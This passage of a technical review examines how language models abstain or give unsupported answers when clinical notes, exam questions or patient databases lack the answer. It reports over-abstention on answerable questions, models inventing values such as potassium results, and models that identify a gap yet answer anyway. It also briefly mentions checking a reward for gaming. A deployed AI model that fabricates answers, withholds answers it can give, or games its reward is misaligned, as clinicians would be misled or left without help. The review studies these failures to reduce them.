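With a threshold of 0, the system gives a false answer about the ribs. With a threshold of 3, it avoids that error but also abstains on the pneumonia question, even though the report contains the answer. No threshold gets all three questions right, because the unanswerable question has a larger difference than one of the answerable ones.

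A threshold can also fail when the texts get longer. BERT processes a long note in overlapping windows, and the usual code keeps the highest span score and the lowest no-answer score from any window. Extra windows can therefore raise the span score relative to the no-answer score, but can't lower it. As a result, a threshold tuned on short radiology reports will tend to accept too many false answers on longer discharge summaries.

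### A second model that checks

Some systems use a separate model to decide whether a question can be answered. An answerability classifier uses the question and the source to estimate the probability that the source is sufficient, before the system attempts an answer. A verifier runs after the system has proposed an answer, and checks whether the text around the answer supports it as a response to the question. If the system proposes "No pneumothorax" in response to a question about rib fractures, the verifier only has to detect that the sentence is not about ribs, which is easier than establishing that the whole report never mentions them.

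The drawback is that a verifier checks only the answer it receives. If the first model answers the catheter question with "left lung base", a good verifier will reject that answer, and the system will abstain even though the report gives the catheter's position. To avoid this, the system would have to get another candidate answer.

A verifier also has to work better than raising the system's threshold for answering. System B in the scoring section gave false answers to 30% of unanswerable questions and abstained on 6.7% of answerable ones. Suppose a verifier rejects 60% of System B's false answers and 10% of its answers to answerable questions. The false-answer rate falls to 12% and the over-abstention rate rises to 16%. System A had rates of 10% and 15%. If System A is System B with a higher threshold, raising the threshold gives lower rates of both errors than adding the verifier, and takes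 less computation.

### Permission to abstain

The easiest method with a general-purpose language model is to tell it when to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* tested a two-sentence prompt that tells the model to answer if the given information allows it and otherwise to abstain. The 744 test questions included maths problems with a missing premise and exam questions in history and science. With the prompt, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B abstained on 74.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%. Abstention on answerable questions rose only from 0% to 0.6%, and accuracy on them hardly changed.

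Instructions don't always work this well. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five reasoning models to reply "I don't know" to maths problems that lacked information. The weakest model did so on only 17% of these problems and the best on 54%.

Instructing a model to look for false premises can also make it object to sound questions. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested models on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. With the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B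 challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so it objected more often but was no better at telling the two apart.

The task probably explains much of the difference between these results. A model that works through a maths problem will usually reach the step where it needs the missing number. To catch a false premise, it needs a fact from outside the question. A dose missing from a discharge summary is closer to the maths problem, though the model has to search more text to be sure the dose isn't there.

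### Why confidence is a poor test

Many systems abstain when the model has low confidence in its answer. Wagner tested whether this method detects unanswerable questions, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with ones that have no determinate answer, such as philosophical puzzles. Each question fell into one of three classes: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, or unanswerable.

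Wagner compared two signals. The first was the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The second was an answerability score from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model answers. The table shows the average standardised scores for Gemma 2 2B.

| Class of question | Confidence | Answerability score |
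|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but it is about the same for the last two. The answerability score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones but barely differs between right and wrong answers.

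The other models show the same pattern. Wagner measures each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. In distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and the probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

A likely reason, as with Kamath and colleagues' model, is that confidence measures only how far one answer stands out from the alternatives. If a note omits the dose of a common drug, a model may have high confidence in the usual dose. If the note gives an odd dose of a rare drug in a badly formatted list, the model may have low confidence in the right answer. A confidence threshold could easily accept the invented dose and reject the real one.

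Confidence does work as a signal of a missing answer when the question disrupts the model's fluency. It scored 0.90 on questions about made-up countries. Unanswerable questions that the model answers fluently are more dangerous, because confidence is less likely to reveal that the answer is missing.

The probe's scores on SelfAware are inflated because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions use different vocabulary. A classifier that used only which words appeared in the question scored 0.87. On CREPE, where wording is a much weaker clue, the probe scored 0.69 to 0.73 and confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether a question's premises were sound scored at most 0.67. The probe is still the best of these signals, but its near-perfect performance on SelfAware does not carry over to CREPE.

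Neither dataset supplies a source, so these results bear only indirectly on patient notes. But Zhang and colleagues' classifiers also did well on SQuAD 2.0, which supplies passages, so internal signals also seem useful for detecting when a text lacks the answer, at least when the questions resemble the training data.

Wagner suggests that the system answer only when both scores pass their own thresholds. The thresholds had to ensure, with statistical guarantees, that the system answered at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 16 test questions correctly. The two-threshold policy kept 12 of those answers (75%), while a confidence threshold alone kept 5 (31%). The two-threshold policy met both limits on only two of the five models.

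### When the signal is there and the model answers anyway

Liu and colleagues trained similar probes on reasoning models as they worked through maths problems, half of them unsolvable. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end. The models still often failed to abstain.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. The researchers take the many correct explanations as further evidence that the models had recognised the problem. This evidence is weaker than that from the probes, because the request itself reveals that something is missing.

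*AbstentionOPSD* gives a more direct test. A judge read only Qwen3-4B's reasoning and recorded whether it explicitly identified missing information or another flaw in the question. The model identified such a flaw in nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. Those cases were about a third of all the unanswerable questions and most of the model's failures. For this model, at least, the larger problem was failing to act on the flaws it identified.

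Liu and colleagues' remedy has three steps:

1. At the end of each segment of reasoning, a probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, a program inserts an instruction that warns of possible missing information and forbids assumptions.
3. The program also pushes the model to finish early, so that it doesn't go round in circles.

| Model | Correct abstention | Made-up answers | Correct on answerable questions |
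|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 27.8% → 15.7% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 25.0% → 14.8% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 16.6% → 12.4% | 60.9% → 61.6% |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because the models often ran out of space while still reasoning. These unfinished replies made up two-thirds of the Llama model's original failures to abstain. The method mostly turned unfinished replies into abstentions, and it reduced false answers by a smaller amount. Stopping the model early without the warning increased false answers, from 27.8% to 33.4% for the Llama model.

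A probe's scores can also determine which questions get a special prompt. Wagner gave the instruction to check for false assumptions only to the 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores. Llama 3.1 8B challenged 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of those without. Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but by the usual definition, precision (the share of challenges that were justified) rose from 56% to 75%. The test had equal numbers of each kind of question. At the same rates, if only a quarter of the questions had false premises, as in CREPE, half of the challenges would be mistaken.

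### Steering

Steering changes a model's internal activity, whereas a probe only reads it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* used three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, a set of maths problems and a set of questions with false premises. For each dataset, the researchers subtracted a model's average activity on the answerable questions from its average on the unanswerable ones. The difference is a list of numbers called a direction. They combined the three directions into one and added it to the model's activity while it wrote its reply.

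Adding the combined direction made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of questions from TriviaQA, which was not used to find it. Those questions all had answers, and the models had not abstained on them before. Subtracting the direction made the models abstain on only 10% to 22% of unanswerable questions where they had always abstained before.

This shows that the direction strongly influences abstention, but it doesn't help a model recognise a missing answer, since it acts on every question alike. When the researchers also tried it on 50 openings to casual conversations, abstention rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama 3.1 normally replied to "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with steering it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to hold back, even though the researchers derived it from unanswerable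 questions.

A hospital could limit such a shift to questions where a probe or classifier indicates that the answer is missing. The results would then depend on how accurate the probe or classifier is, and an ordinary instruction might work just as well.

### Rewarding correct abstention

Training can make abstention part of the model's ordinary behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters using these rewards:

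| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", correctly naming what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A second language model compares the system's explanation of why the answer is missing with a reference explanation. This extra step is worthwhile because an explanation such as "the note gives the drug but no dose" is more useful to a clinician than a bare refusal.

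The rewards also imply a threshold. When the trained model answered an answerable question, it was right about 72% of the time. When it abstained on an unanswerable one, it named the missing information about 81% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the question is answerable, answering has an expected reward of 0.72*p*. Abstaining has an expected reward of

(1 − *p*)(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.81) − *p*.

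Abstaining is better only when *p* is below about 34%. This threshold implies that a false answer is about half as bad as an over-abstention, by the formula in the scoring section. Many hospitals would consider a false answer worse, so they would need to change the rewards before using this method.

Liang and colleagues varied the training to see what each part contributed:

| Training | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
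|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty for over-abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Full method | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

A model given similar training without unanswerable questions was about 10 points more accurate than the full method and almost never over-abstained. This comparison gives a better estimate of how much learning to abstain reduced performance than a comparison with the original model does, because the original abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Compared with the original, the full method raised accuracy and barely changed over-abstention.

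Some of the gain may also come from learning that "I don't know" is an allowed reply, since the original model's rate of correct abstention rose to 59.2% when the prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

A simpler scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a confidence target of 50%. Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, is designed to reward abstention more on hard questions and less on easy ones. The model attempts each question eight times, and TIAR calculates *p̂*, the share of right answers among the attempts that didn't abstain. It then adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for the attempts that did. If one answer is right, four are wrong and three attempts abstain, *p̂* is 0.2 and each abstention gains 0.6. If four are right and one is wrong, each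 abstention loses 0.6.

The improvement over the fixed rewards is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher F1 for abstentions on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, which is about what chance would produce if the two methods were equally good. On maths problems with missing information, F1 fell from 78.9 to 77.6 for Llama and rose from 92.9 to 94.0 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 90.3% to 91.7% for Llama and from 98.3% to 98.5% for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of this size may be noise.

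A more basic limitation is that all 656 of TIAR's training questions had answers. The method rewards abstention when the model tends to get a question wrong. In Wagner's terms, this teaches the model to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from recognising that a source has no answer.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often identify the missing information early and carry on regardless. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that they need at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify it. The paper's reward, called SURE, penalises the rest:

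reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first one that identifies missing information. For an unanswerable question, a correct abstention counts as a correct reply. If the model identifies the gap in sentence 10, abstains correctly and stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92. If it goes on for 40 sentences before abstaining, it earns 0.63. A model could cheat by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers checked for this and found that the reasoning got shorter instead.

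Correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points across four models according to the results section, or by 14.7% according to the abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The paper doesn't report over-abstention separately, so the 3-point drop may include both wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions.

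The experiment supports a smaller role for shorter reasoning than the title suggests. Rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention, with a 2-point loss of accuracy. Every version was trained on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable, which may account for much of the gain. The clearer benefit of SURE is that it saves computing time without the accuracy loss of a plain length penalty.

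### Training on one question

*AbstentionOPSD* used a single unanswerable question, about the price of a 36-minute call from a payphone. The question gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but leaves out the initial rate. The method makes two copies of the same model:

1. One copy, the student, sees only the question and writes 32 replies.
2. The other copy, the teacher, also sees the instruction to abstain if the information is insufficient. For each word of the student's replies, it calculates how likely it would have been to write that word.
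3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After ten such updates, the student no longer needs the instruction.

The model gets no reward for a correct answer and is not told that the question is unanswerable. Correct abstention by Qwen3-4B rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% with the instruction alone. Unsupported answers after the model had identified a gap while reasoning fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. However, over-abstention rose from 0% to 3.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%.

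The missing information appears to cause the improvement. When the researchers restored the sentence with the initial rate and repeated the training, correct abstention stayed near its original level, at 45.8%. Five short questions with no mathematics, each missing information needed to answer it, raised correct abstention to 76.7% on average.

The method can only strengthen a response that the instruction already produces, and the published results cover a single family of models. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored lower with the method (64.1%) than with the instruction alone (69.6%). Longer training also gradually increased over-abstention on difficult science questions. The paper suggests that a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise. Such a model might tell a clinician that a note lacks an answer when the model has failed to understand the note.

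## How do clinical systems behave when the notes lack the answer?

A radiology report is short enough for a language model to read in full, so a failed search can't explain a false answer. Sinha and McDonald gave 13 models the questions in RadQA's test set and told them to copy the shortest stretch of the report that answers the question or to mark the question unanswerable. The table shows the results when the prompt included no worked examples.

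| Model | F1 | FAR | OAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.701 | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.701 | 15.6% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.686 | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.681 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
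| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.672 | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.669 | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Eleven of the 13 models have an F1 between 0.669 and 0.738, but their false-answer rates range from 11.7% to 26.0%. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2 have nearly the same F1, but DeepSeek gave 40 false answers and GPT-OSS gave 20. DeepSeek made up most of the F1 it lost to false answers by answering a few more of the answerable questions and choosing slightly better spans.

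When the models answered an answerable question, their answers nearly always came from the right part of the report. Only 1.9% of all replies were answers that shared almost no words with the reference, whereas 13.1% either answered an unanswerable question or failed to answer an answerable one. Many other answers lost points because they started or ended in a slightly different place from the reference.

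Newer models did not always give fewer false answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 26, compared with 18 for the older Sonnet 4.5, but it declined to answer 44 answerable questions, compared with Sonnet 4.5's 59. Sonnet 5 seems to answer more readily, though a difference of eight false answers could be chance. With 154 unanswerable questions, Sinha and McDonald could statistically distinguish only Maverick's, Scout's and DeepSeek's false-answer rates from Sonnet 4.5's.

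### Adding one unanswerable example

Putting worked examples in the prompt is a common way to improve a model without training it. Sinha and McDonald tried four prompts. The first had no examples, the second had one, an answerable question about a Findings section, the third added an answerable question about an Impression section, and the fourth added an unanswerable question.

To separate changes in span choice from changes in the decision to answer, let *d*(*q*) be the change in the score on question *q*, *n* the number of questions, and *E* the set of answerable questions that the model answers with both prompts. Then

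change in F1 = (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*q*) for *q* in *E* + (1/*n*) Σ *d*(*q*) for *q* not in *E*.

The first term is extraction. The second is the answerability shift, which covers new abstentions, new answers and changed decisions on unanswerable questions.

Suppose a new prompt changes the result on three questions in a ten-question test. The model picks a better span for one, raising its score from 0.5 to 0.9. It abstains on another, where its answer had scored 0.8, and it correctly abstains on an unanswerable question that it used to answer. F1 rises by 0.06, of which 0.04 comes from extraction and 0.02 from answerability, but better spans alone could have produced the same total.

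The two answerable examples raised the average F1 of the 13 models from 0.692 to 0.706, and adding the unanswerable one lowered it to 0.693. Almost all of that drop came from the answerability shift (−0.0127), with extraction contributing +0.0001. The unanswerable example made the models abstain more often but barely changed how well they found answer spans.

The unanswerable example removed 73 false answers across the 13 models and added 18, a net reduction of 55, but it also produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. About three-quarters of these abstentions replaced an answer with an F1 of at least 0.5, which Sinha and McDonald count as good. The withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the answers the models kept, so the models were hardly better than chance at selecting which answers to withdraw.

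Some models also began answering questions they had previously declined. Allowing for these, the published rates imply about 222 more over-abstentions and 55 fewer false answers, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if a false answer is at least four times as bad as an over-abstention. Llama 4 Scout accounts for 34 of the 55 avoided false answers. The other 12 models together added between seven and eight over-abstentions for each false answer they avoided.

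Scout's results also show how much a prompt can change the balance between the two errors. Its false-answer rate was 26.0% with no examples, 40.3% with one answerable example, 34.4% with two, and 12.3% after the unanswerable example. Adding one answerable example to show Scout the right format would have made it much more likely to answer questions the report doesn't answer. Sinha and McDonald recommend setting a target for the false-answer rate and measuring it again whenever the prompt changes.

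The choice of example may partly explain the lost answers. The question is about stones in the gallbladder, but the report describes a patient whose gallbladder has been removed and who has a stone in the common bile duct. The prompt's only explanation is that the report does not mention the information. However, a patient without a gallbladder can't have gallbladder stones, so a physician might reasonably answer "no". An example like this could teach a model to abstain whenever a question requires medical inference, as many RadQA questions do. Sinha and McDonald used only one set of examples and suggest testing others, from plain omissions to near misses. They also can't separate the effect of adding an unanswerable example from the effect of adding any third example.

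### Checking with the other models

Their second experiment changed only whether a model answered. For each model and question, a program counted how many of the other 12 models answered. If the count was below a threshold, the program replaced the model's answer with an abstention. It never added an answer or changed a span, so this "consensus gate" could lower the false-answer rate but risked more over-abstention.

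Sinha and McDonald randomly split the reports in half 200 times, each time choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 on one half and testing it on the other. With no examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 percentage points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point, with no detectable change in F1. On the full test set, each model would give about six fewer false answers and five more over-abstentions, a much better trade-off than with the unanswerable example.

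Most of the benefit went to the models that gave the most false answers. DeepSeek's false-answer rate fell by 14.4 points and Scout's by 9.9. When all the models shared one threshold, it was most often four, so the gate withdrew an answer if fewer than four of the other 12 models had given one. This catches a model's individual mistakes but does nothing when most models give a false answer. A hospital would also have to run 13 models on every question. Using just one other model as a check typically lowered the false-answer rate by 4.9 points, but it also lowered F1 by 0.013.

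The gate's success suggests that the decision to answer can improve separately from extraction. Consistent with this, the study also found that, on reports with both answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that extracted better spans for the answerable ones was no less likely to give false answers to the unanswerable ones. This test was weak because each report had only about four answerable questions for estimating a model's performance.

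All these results come from 104 reports at one hospital, and the unanswerable questions come from only 57 of them. Radiology reports are also much shorter than the records clinicians usually have to search.

### Longer records

*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested models on the histories of 385 patients in MIMIC-IV, with a median of ten visits each. A language model turned each patient's structured data into a series of conversations between the patient and a clinician. The benchmark includes 1,500 questions about events, mostly laboratory tests, that are in the patient's data but not in the conversations. A typical question asks for the patient's potassium on a particular date, and the correct reply is "insufficient information".

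Four models answered the questions with different versions of the history. The table gives their average rate of correct abstention, alongside their accuracy on another 1,500 questions that ask for a laboratory value the full conversation does contain.

| What the model sees | Abstains when the fact is missing | Gives the right value when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Last visit only | 92.4% | 14% |
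| Short summary | 81.4% | 36% |
| Five visits found by a search | 79.8% | 78% |
| Full conversation | 76.3% | 81% |
| Table of events by visit | 53.5% | 90% |

All four models abstained most when given only the last visit, and Wang and colleagues conclude that adding earlier visits makes abstention worse. But they also point out that a program that always abstained would score 100% on the unstated facts. A model given only the last visit behaves almost like that program, because most of the laboratory values are from earlier visits and it is reasonable to decline almost every question without them.

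If a model receives only the last visit and the value is recorded elsewhere in the chart, the model is correct to abstain under the definition of answerability used for datasets. The question is unanswerable because someone chose to give the model only that visit. A clinician who knows the chart contains the value will still consider this an over-abstention. A hospital therefore needs to measure over-abstention against the whole record, even if the system passes only part of it to the model.

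The full conversation also has a disadvantage, because models given it answered about a quarter of the questions whose answers it lacked. Wang and colleagues examined 307 of these replies. Roughly a third were abstentions in words that the scoring program had not recognised. About 54% of the rest gave a specific invented value, and most of the others were a bare "yes" or "no". The models differed a good deal. With the full conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 91% of the missing facts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 75%, although they were about equally good at finding values that were present.

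*MedLoCoMo* (2026) uses even longer histories, averaging about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens per patient. These are also conversations that a model generated from MIMIC-IV. A third of the questions are unanswerable, and the overall score is the share of all questions handled correctly. A system that always abstained would therefore score about 33%, and six of the 13 models scored lower than that. Four of those six almost never abstained, and three of those four were built for medicine.

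A model can get a higher overall score while answering fewer of the answerable questions correctly, if it abstains on more of the unanswerable ones. On questions that require several admissions, Qwen3.5-27B answered 31.3% of the answerable ones correctly, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B answered 44.6%. The larger model still scored higher overall, 51.6% to 42.7%, because it abstained on 92.3% of the unanswerable questions and the smaller one on only 39.0%. A hospital that wanted to trace a patient's history across admissions might prefer the smaller model if someone was going to check every answer. *MedLoCoMo* advises readers to look at the separate scores for this reason. When the evidence was in one admission, GPT-5.1 answered 88.4% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 89.0% of the unanswerable ones. Across several admissions, it still declined 91.4% of the unanswerable questions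 but answered only 39.9% of the answerable ones correctly.

LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about long patient documents, has three tasks, and the third tests whether a model recognises missing information. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) counts LongHealth among the easiest of its medical tests and reports average scores of 0.829 and 0.802 on the first two tasks across a large collection of models. Those scores don't cover the third task. A model can be good at finding facts in long documents but poor at noticing that one is missing. On single admissions in *MedLoCoMo*, the smaller Qwen model got 72.1% of the answerable questions right but declined only 38.6% of the unanswerable ones.

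### Exam questions with a fact removed

Patient records are hard to obtain, so many tests of abstention in medicine start from licensing-exam questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* uses about 1,000 questions from a public set and 1,000 from a commercial one. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. Each question appears in four versions: the original, the original with an option to abstain, one without its most informative fact, and one with both changes.

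Reviewers checked 50 of the altered questions to see whether removing a fact had made them unsafe to answer. They reached a judgement on 49. They judged that a clinician would have deferred, asked for more information or ordered tests on 38 of these, and could still have answered with confidence on the other 11.

The Qwen models in this check abstained on only five of the 38, or 13%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%, and even 27% is low. The models also abstained on two of the 11 that a clinician could have answered.

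The instructions probably contributed. The standard prompt said that exactly one option was correct and asked the models to make their "best effort" and output only that option. Models that follow those instructions will tend to guess. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a different prompt for altered exam questions. It said that one option might indicate that the information was insufficient or that the answer was not listed, and told the model to select that option if it was the most appropriate. Afrasyab describes this as close to a best case for abstention, because the prompt suggests abstaining.

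*Knowing When to Abstain* also measured the models' uncertainty by how many options they had to keep for a 90% chance of including the right one. Adding the abstention option increased this number much more than removing the key fact did. The paper takes this as evidence that abstention options make models more aware of uncertainty, but some of the increase could come simply from having one more option to keep. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention.

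Exam questions are a poor substitute for questions about a patient's record because an educated guess is more useful on an exam. A model may still be able to use medical knowledge to find the most likely diagnosis from the symptoms and the list of options when an exam question omits the patient's travel history. But if a discharge summary omits the patient's potassium level, medical knowledge supplies only a normal range, so a model that reports a specific value such as 4.1 is presenting a guess as a measurement.

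The right way to abstain also differs between exam questions and clinical notes. Abstaining on an exam question usually means that the patient needs another test or that someone should ask them a question. When a note lacks an answer, the information may already be elsewhere in the hospital's files. A model trained to abstain on exam questions might recommend a new blood test when the result is already in the laboratory system.

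### What the two errors cost a clinician

A clinician using one of these systems sees answers and "no answer" replies, but not the false-answer rate, and has to decide how far to trust each reply. The counts below are derived from Sinha and McDonald's error rates for four of the models on RadQA. As before, "unsupported" means a false answer, not an answer with the wrong span.

| Model | Answers | Unsupported | "No answer" replies | Report did have an answer |
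|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 419 | 4.3% | 195 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 433 | 4.4% | 181 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | 5.4% | 155 | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 467 | 7.5% | 147 | 19% |

Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest false-answer rate of all 13 models, but 59 of its 195 "no answer" replies (30%) are wrong, compared with 26 of 155 (17%) for Opus 5. To catch these errors, a clinician would have to check the source after every "no answer" reply. Each check takes a minute or two for a radiology report. For a full chart, at the 8.3 minutes per question that Lehman and colleagues cite, 195 checks would take 27 hours.

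Few clinicians would search that often, so the harm from over-abstention depends on what they do instead. If they leave the question open, they lose the help they wanted from the system. If they read "no answer" as "no", they may act as if a finding in the report were absent, which could be as harmful as a false answer. For example, a doctor who asks about a pneumothorax and reads that the report contains no answer might easily conclude that the patient doesn't have one.

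The format of a false answer affects how easily a clinician can catch it. RadQA requires models to copy their answers from the report, so a false answer is normally real text that does not answer the question. If the system answers a question about rib fractures with "No pneumothorax", an attentive reader can see the mismatch. An invented potassium value, given in answer to a question about potassium, shows no such mismatch. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organising patient records, warns that a model given only part of a record may still write a coherent answer, and that the reader can't easily tell which parts came from the record.

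Showing the supporting text with every answer would help readers catch both kinds of false answer, because they could see when the text was irrelevant or absent. It would not help with over-abstention, because the system gives no answer and so shows no text.

How often either error leads to harm is still unknown. Warner and colleagues note that clinicians have begun to use language models built into record systems, but these experiments compared the models' replies with reference labels and did not observe clinicians acting on those replies. Sinha and McDonald state that their two rates do not measure clinical harm, and Wang and colleagues say their test does not measure clinical safety or patient outcomes. To find out, a hospital would have to record what clinicians did after each reply, including whether they opened the chart and what they found.

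### What a "not documented" reply should contain

If a system replies only "insufficient information", a clinician can't tell whether it searched carefully. If a doctor asks for the potassium level on 3 April, a more useful reply would be: "The discharge summary gives no potassium result for 3 April. The nearest is 4.1 on 1 April. I did not search the laboratory tables." The doctor then knows what the system read and where to look next. If they remember seeing the value in the summary, they also have reason to suspect an error.

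If the reply includes the nearest result, a hurried reader may mistake the value from 1 April for the answer, so the date has to be next to the number. The reply also needs to distinguish a note that doesn't mention something from one that records a negative finding. "None documented" could mean either "The report does not mention the ribs" or "The report states that there are no rib fractures."

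For the gallbladder question, a good system would reply that the report mentions no gallbladder stones, that the patient has had the gallbladder removed, and that there is a stone in the common bile duct. That is probably everything the physician wanted to know. In RadQA's format, the system can only mark the question unanswerable or copy a span, and copying the phrase about the duct stone would count as a false answer.

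Free-text scoring can also discourage informative replies. In Wang and colleagues' main results, the scoring program recognised only some ways of saying that information was missing, so it did not count replies such as "no sodium value was reported on that date" as abstentions. When they rescored the same replies with a more lenient program, correct abstention rose from 53.5% to 79.1% with the table of events, and only from 92.4% to 93.0% with the last visit alone. The table had looked by far the worst of the five versions of the history, but much of its apparent failure came from replies that a clinician would have found more useful than the approved phrase. The last visit still came first under the lenient program, though its lead over the full conversation shrank from 16.1 points to 9.2.

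Language models can be more generous than clinicians when judging how a system handles missing information. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether four models acknowledged that information was missing, qualified their reply or asked for more. On a sample of 50 replies, four language models acting as judges rated 66% to 84% as appropriate, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% as appropriate. Changing the judge changed which model appeared safest, partly because judges tended to favour models from their own company.

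Some of the disagreement comes from the test itself. The sample used 33 different shortened messages. Afrasyab considered 14 still answerable and seven to be rewriting or administrative tasks, for which expressing uncertainty makes little sense. But the gap between the judges and the clinicians was wider on cases where shortening the message had removed important clinical information. A hospital that relies on a language model to check its system's "not documented" replies may therefore get a more favourable result than its clinicians would give.

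## What changes when the source is a database of patient records?

Laboratory results, prescriptions and admission times are usually stored in tables, and getting them out requires a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A text-to-SQL system writes the query for clinicians who can't. If a nurse asks for the gender of patient 10026354, the system produces

`SELECT gender FROM patients WHERE subject_id = 10026354`

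and then runs it and returns the result. The model usually works from the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, because the records themselves are far too long to read. It therefore has to judge answerability from column names and from whatever its queries return.

A wrong query can also return a plausible result, so readers can't spot the mistake from the result alone. In the tests for *M3*, Claude Sonnet 4 counted 44 current patients aged 60 or above because it included everyone in that age group without a recorded date of death. The expected answer was 1, because only one of them was still in hospital.

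### Three ways for an answer to be missing

A user may ask for information that the database has no column for. One example in *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) is a request for a patient's address. The schema has no address column, but a model can still write a query that selects `admission_location` and renames it `address`. The query runs without an error and returns the place the patient was admitted from, such as the emergency room, as the address.

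The request may also be beyond what a query can compute. *SCARE* gives the example of clustering patients by medication pattern. The prescriptions are all in the database, but SQL is designed to select, count and rank records, not to find groups of similar patients. A system might instead count how many patients took each drug, which answers a different question. A system that could also run Python code could do the clustering, so answerability here depends on the system's tools as well as the source.

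A valid query may return nothing. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which insulin dose a patient first received after their potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The potassium result is from 10:00, and the record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00 but none after 10:00. A correct query returns no rows, but one that ignores the order of events returns the 09:00 dose.

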